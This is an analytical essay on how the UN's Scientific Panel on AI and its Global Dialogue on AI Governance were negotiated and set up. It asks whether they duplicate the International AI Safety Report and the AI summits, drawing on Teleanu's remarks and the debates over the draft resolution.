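Canela's division is sensible in principle, but WSIS also has its own goals, and the compact has created new bodies. EuroDIG's participants proposed the smaller, practical step of having non-voting liaisons between the Internet Governance Forum's advisory group and the UN's new Scientific Panel on AI. The advisory group met in Nairobi that June and left the idea for a later discussion.

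## What can the UN add that other AI initiatives cannot?

Teleanu's known remarks on what the UN could do about AI date from the last week of May 2024, four months before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact. She wanted the compact to better reflect the needs of developing countries, but didn't argue that the UN should lead. According to Digital Watch's transcript of the Geneva session, she repeated a remark she had just heard from the ambassador of Mauritius, that people were discussing AI while some places still had no electricity. She also thought officials needed training in much more than inclusive public services, the only kind the compact's draft paragraph covered. She passed on requests from Arab and African communities for more attention to languages and cultures.

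Teleanu covered the needs of small islands in more detail in her slides from two days earlier. Beside several commitments, she listed needs that Caribbean and small-island internet forums had identified in 2023, such as networks that can withstand natural hazards. She also wondered whether the negotiators had missed an opportunity on submarine cables. She listed no such needs beside the AI commitments, but asked what exactly the proposed scientific panel was "expected to do" and what would happen to its outputs.

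Renata Dwan, the UN adviser who spoke alongside Teleanu in Geneva, welcomed the approaches to AI that groups of states were already developing outside the UN. Many governments were also writing national strategies, and Dwan argued that a yearly dialogue would let every country compare all of these efforts. Her argument is about including every country, but the UN could do that and still not bring about the later changes in particular countries that concern Teleanu.

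Dwan was right that most countries are missing from the smaller groups. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American think tank AEI, repeats a World Economic Forum count in which 118 countries belonged to no significant international AI governance initiative, while seven countries, all developed, belonged to every one. The count must leave out UNESCO's recommendation, which all of UNESCO's member states at the time adopted. It therefore describes initiatives outside the UN and doesn't show that most countries have had no say in AI governance.

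### How governments designed the Panel and the Dialogue

In the compact's zero draft, which Digital Watch reproduces, the Scientific Panel would have reported every six months, issued early warnings when necessary, and drawn on monitoring that countries and regions already did. The yearly dialogue would have promoted safety standards developed through the AI summits, so the UN would have spread the summits' work instead of competing with it. The ambassadors who led the talks wrote that international governance could "help avoid overlap and fragmentation of AI efforts".

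Six weeks later, they cut the six-month interval, the early warnings and the Panel's support for academic partnerships, according to Teleanu's slides. They also scheduled the yearly meeting alongside major UN conferences to avoid a separate trip. Arguably, no international body clearly provided early warnings, so removing them did little to reduce duplication.

The adopted compact contained only a short commitment on each body. Governments asked the Panel to draw on existing initiatives and research networks, and agreed to hold the Dialogue alongside existing UN meetings. They left the rest to a General Assembly resolution, on which Costa Rica and Spain led negotiations during the first eight months of 2025. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* calendar lists 14 consultations, briefings and readings between January and June, before either body existed, which is a lot of work for a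 small mission.

Costa Rica and Spain first proposed an elaborate Panel. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes a committee of 20 experts in charge of the work and an advisory committee of 40 to help them. Under the draft, which the International Chamber of Commerce reproduced beside its own comments (ICC (2025)), the Panel would also have identified gaps in training and biases in AI models. To avoid creating a new bureaucracy, the drafters proposed that staff from ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office support both committees.

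The first revision, on 15 May, merged the two committees into a single Panel of 40 that would synthesise existing research, but it also added a new body, the Plenary on AI. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the Plenary would have met twice a year as a subsidiary of the General Assembly, discussed the Panel's work and decided where the next Dialogue took place. It would also have elected half of the 20-member committee that appointed the Panel.

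The second revision of the draft resolution, dated 4 June, dropped the proposed Plenary after less than three weeks. The Panel would instead report to an ordinary meeting of the General Assembly, and the Secretary-General would propose its members after an open call, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The change removed two meetings a year and a layer of elections, but also the only proposed body in which governments could have followed AI continuously and noticed when UN bodies were duplicating each other's work.

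Governments found it harder to decide what the Dialogue should produce. The first revision provided for a declaration that the General Assembly would adopt. The second, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), replaced this with only a chapter on AI in the compact's 2027 review. The fourth revision, issued under the same title on 17 July, restored a negotiated declaration that companies and civil society could endorse. The final text dropped the declaration again. Instead, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings", which will feed into the review.

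The General Assembly adopted that text as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) contains several limits that should prevent duplication:

- The Panel may only synthesise and analyse existing research, in one yearly report that must not prescribe policy. It can add short papers on particular themes.
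- The Dialogue lasts at most two days and takes place beside another UN event, first AI for Good in Geneva and then a science and technology forum in New York in 2027.
- The Secretary-General must find staff within existing resources, and efforts to close gaps in skills should build on existing schemes.
- Neither body deals with military AI.

These limits mostly concern money and meetings. Governments didn't mention the OECD, the AI summits or the International AI Safety Report, although the compact's zero draft had mentioned the summits. They left the Panel and the Dialogue to work out how to avoid duplicating those efforts.

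The cuts also worried civil society groups. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published two weeks after the second revision, Global Partners Digital saw important improvements in the first revision but doubted that the two bodies would live up to their promise on human rights and transparency. The second revision also no longer named the agencies that would support the bodies, but this cut made little practical difference. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* lists ITU, UNESCO, the digital technology office and the Secretary-General's office in the Dialogue's secretariat.

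### The first results

Governments had adopted the resolution without a vote, but they did not reach consensus on the Panel's members. The General Assembly approved the 40 members in February 2026 by an overwhelming vote, with the United States strongly objecting, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. There were more than 2,600 candidates, IT-Online reports. The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

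The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) came out shortly before the first Dialogue. Besides safety, its nearly 60 pages cover health, education and agriculture, the economy, the environment, human rights, culture and children. According to IISD's summary, the Panel mainly warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio added that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests were largely determining the speed and direction of AI development. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN's own wider approach to AI strengthens the concentration the Panel described.

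The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* describes four themes of discussion: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights. Several speakers made points similar to Teleanu's from two years earlier. Lacina Koné, who heads an alliance for digital development in Africa, said that people want better jobs, health, education and public services, not better AI. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, pointed out that many countries lack the capacity to oversee AI. Linda Bonyo, of a digital law organisation in Nairobi, complained that even well-meaning discussions happen disproportionately in Geneva.

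It is hard to tell how widely countries took part in the Dialogue. eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026) counts more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries, but that covers a whole week of events, including the AI for Good summit and the WSIS Forum, and many of those people may not have attended the Dialogue. The attendance figures also don't show which countries had a specialist there.

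The Dialogue's formal output is a summary by its co-chairs. Global Partners Digital notes that this summary carries less political weight because governments don't negotiate it. But the co-chairs can record disagreements that diplomats would have deleted from a joint text.

Teleanu's question about the Panel's outputs now has a formal answer. The Panel presents its report at the Dialogue, the co-chairs summarise the discussion, and their summaries feed into the 2027 review. UN agencies are also supposed to take the Panel's work into account when they help countries. But nobody has to act on any of it, and the resolution provides no new money for the help that Teleanu wanted. It only encourages governments, companies and foundations to donate, for example to pay for delegates' travel.

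### Does the UN repeat the Safety Report and the summits?

The table applies Teleanu's test to the bodies most like the Panel and the Dialogue. The comparison is not hers.

| Body | Main task | Who takes part | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific Panel | Synthesise research on AI's risks, opportunities and impacts | 40 experts, at most two of any nationality | Yearly report to all UN members |
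| International AI Safety Report | Synthesise research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | More than 100 experts, with advisers from about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Periodic report, most recently before the February 2026 summit |
| Global Dialogue | Exchange experience and views on governance | All UN members, companies, civil society and academics | Co-chairs' summary |
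| AI summits | Win political support and company pledges | Governments and companies that the host invites | Declarations and voluntary pledges |

The Panel and the Safety Report partly overlap because both review existing research on risk. The drafters increased the overlap by dropping the Panel's early warnings and its own work on model biases. The Panel adds subjects that the Safety Report leaves out, such as agriculture and culture, and has a mandate from the whole General Assembly. A government that distrusts a report led from outside the UN may listen to experts it helped to appoint.

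Bengio's role in both the Panel and the Safety Report should make coordination easier, because he can stop the two teams from defining the same risk differently or asking researchers for the same evidence twice. But two reports under one scientist are a weaker check on each other than two independent ones, and critics of his views on AI risk may discount both. The Panel would waste the least effort if it started from the Safety Report's findings on risk and spent its own time on development and human rights, where Teleanu saw the greater need.

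The Dialogue overlaps less with the summits. A summit host can invite a few governments and the leading companies and press them for promises, though the companies' record of keeping them after Seoul was poor. The Dialogue can't extract promises, but no host can exclude a country from it. United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres said in 2025 that the Dialogue would complement the work of the OECD, the G7 and regional organisations.

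Some of the claims for the Dialogue go too far, though. Guterres also said that every country would have a seat at the table "for the first time", and Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, called the Dialogue the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance, according to UN News (2026). UNESCO's members had already negotiated a global text on AI ethics in 2021. The Dialogue is new in being a regular meeting on AI governance in general, under the General Assembly, with a scientific report to discuss.

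### Should the UN coordinate AI governance at all?

The United States argued in 2024 that new UN mechanisms for AI were premature. Teleanu shared some of that caution. She wanted to know what the Panel would do before governments created it, but there is no record of her asking for a delay. The argument about timing is weaker now that the Panel has reported within about five months of its appointment. Continued American opposition is a bigger problem, because many of the leading AI companies are American and the Panel will need their cooperation to assess models that only the companies can examine.

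Other critics think the UN has the wrong structure for governing AI. In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, prefer distributed networks of governments, companies and experts to a central body. Such networks can adapt as the technology changes, and one government can't easily block them all. Teleanu's remedies fit this view fairly well, since she asked for better connections between processes rather than a single authority. But a network mainly helps its members, and the Dialogue may be the easiest way for the 118 countries outside the smaller groups to take part in global AI governance.

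The Council on Foreign Relations piece that accepts fragmentation is mostly about national rules, so it conflicts with Teleanu less than it first appears. She was concerned with international bodies repeating each other's work, and companies can learn to follow several different laws without two UN agencies having to send out the same survey. Some of the UN's supporters don't expect identical rules either. At the Geneva Dialogue, according to ITU, Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, argued that countries can govern AI differently and still work together if they share standards and evidence.

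Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine and colleagues come closest to Teleanu's position in *Global AI governance* (2024). They describe the field as a weak regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions with no single body in charge. They would strengthen it instead of building a new central institution, which they think would be hard to create because states are rivals and existing international bodies work poorly. Teleanu also wanted stronger links between existing processes, most clearly in data governance. This argument counts against the Panel and the Dialogue because they are new, but governments gave them so little power that they can strengthen existing institutions only by supplying evidence and a place to share information.

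The argument for central coordination is that somebody must be able to tell two bodies to stop doing the same work. Guterres hoped in 2025 that the Dialogue would provide a "stable home for AI governance coordination efforts". The Dialogue meets for two days a year and can expose duplication, but the resolution doesn't let it assign tasks or close initiatives. Agencies that want to keep their work would resist a stronger coordinator, and so would governments that don't want the UN directing AI policy. For now, the UN is better suited to comparing approaches than to coordinating them.

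### Guterres's call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported that month in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

The framework does not have to add another process. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must already seek common understandings among governments on the priorities for AI governance, and the compact's review is due around Guterres's deadline. Governments could widen those consultations and adopt the result at the review. If they opened separate talks instead, diplomats would negotiate overlapping texts on AI in the same year, and small missions would struggle to follow both.

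Independent oversight would require governments to expand the Panel's mandate considerably or create a new body. The Panel reviews published research and may not prescribe policy, the Dialogue is a discussion, and neither can inspect a company or check whether a government has kept its commitments. The leaders behind the Finnish and Norwegian call of September 2026 had also asked UN members to consider a body that could verify compliance. One body could serve both proposals, but governments would have to agree on that before either group started building its own.

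Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he won't be in office for the 2027 review. At that review, governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue under their present terms.
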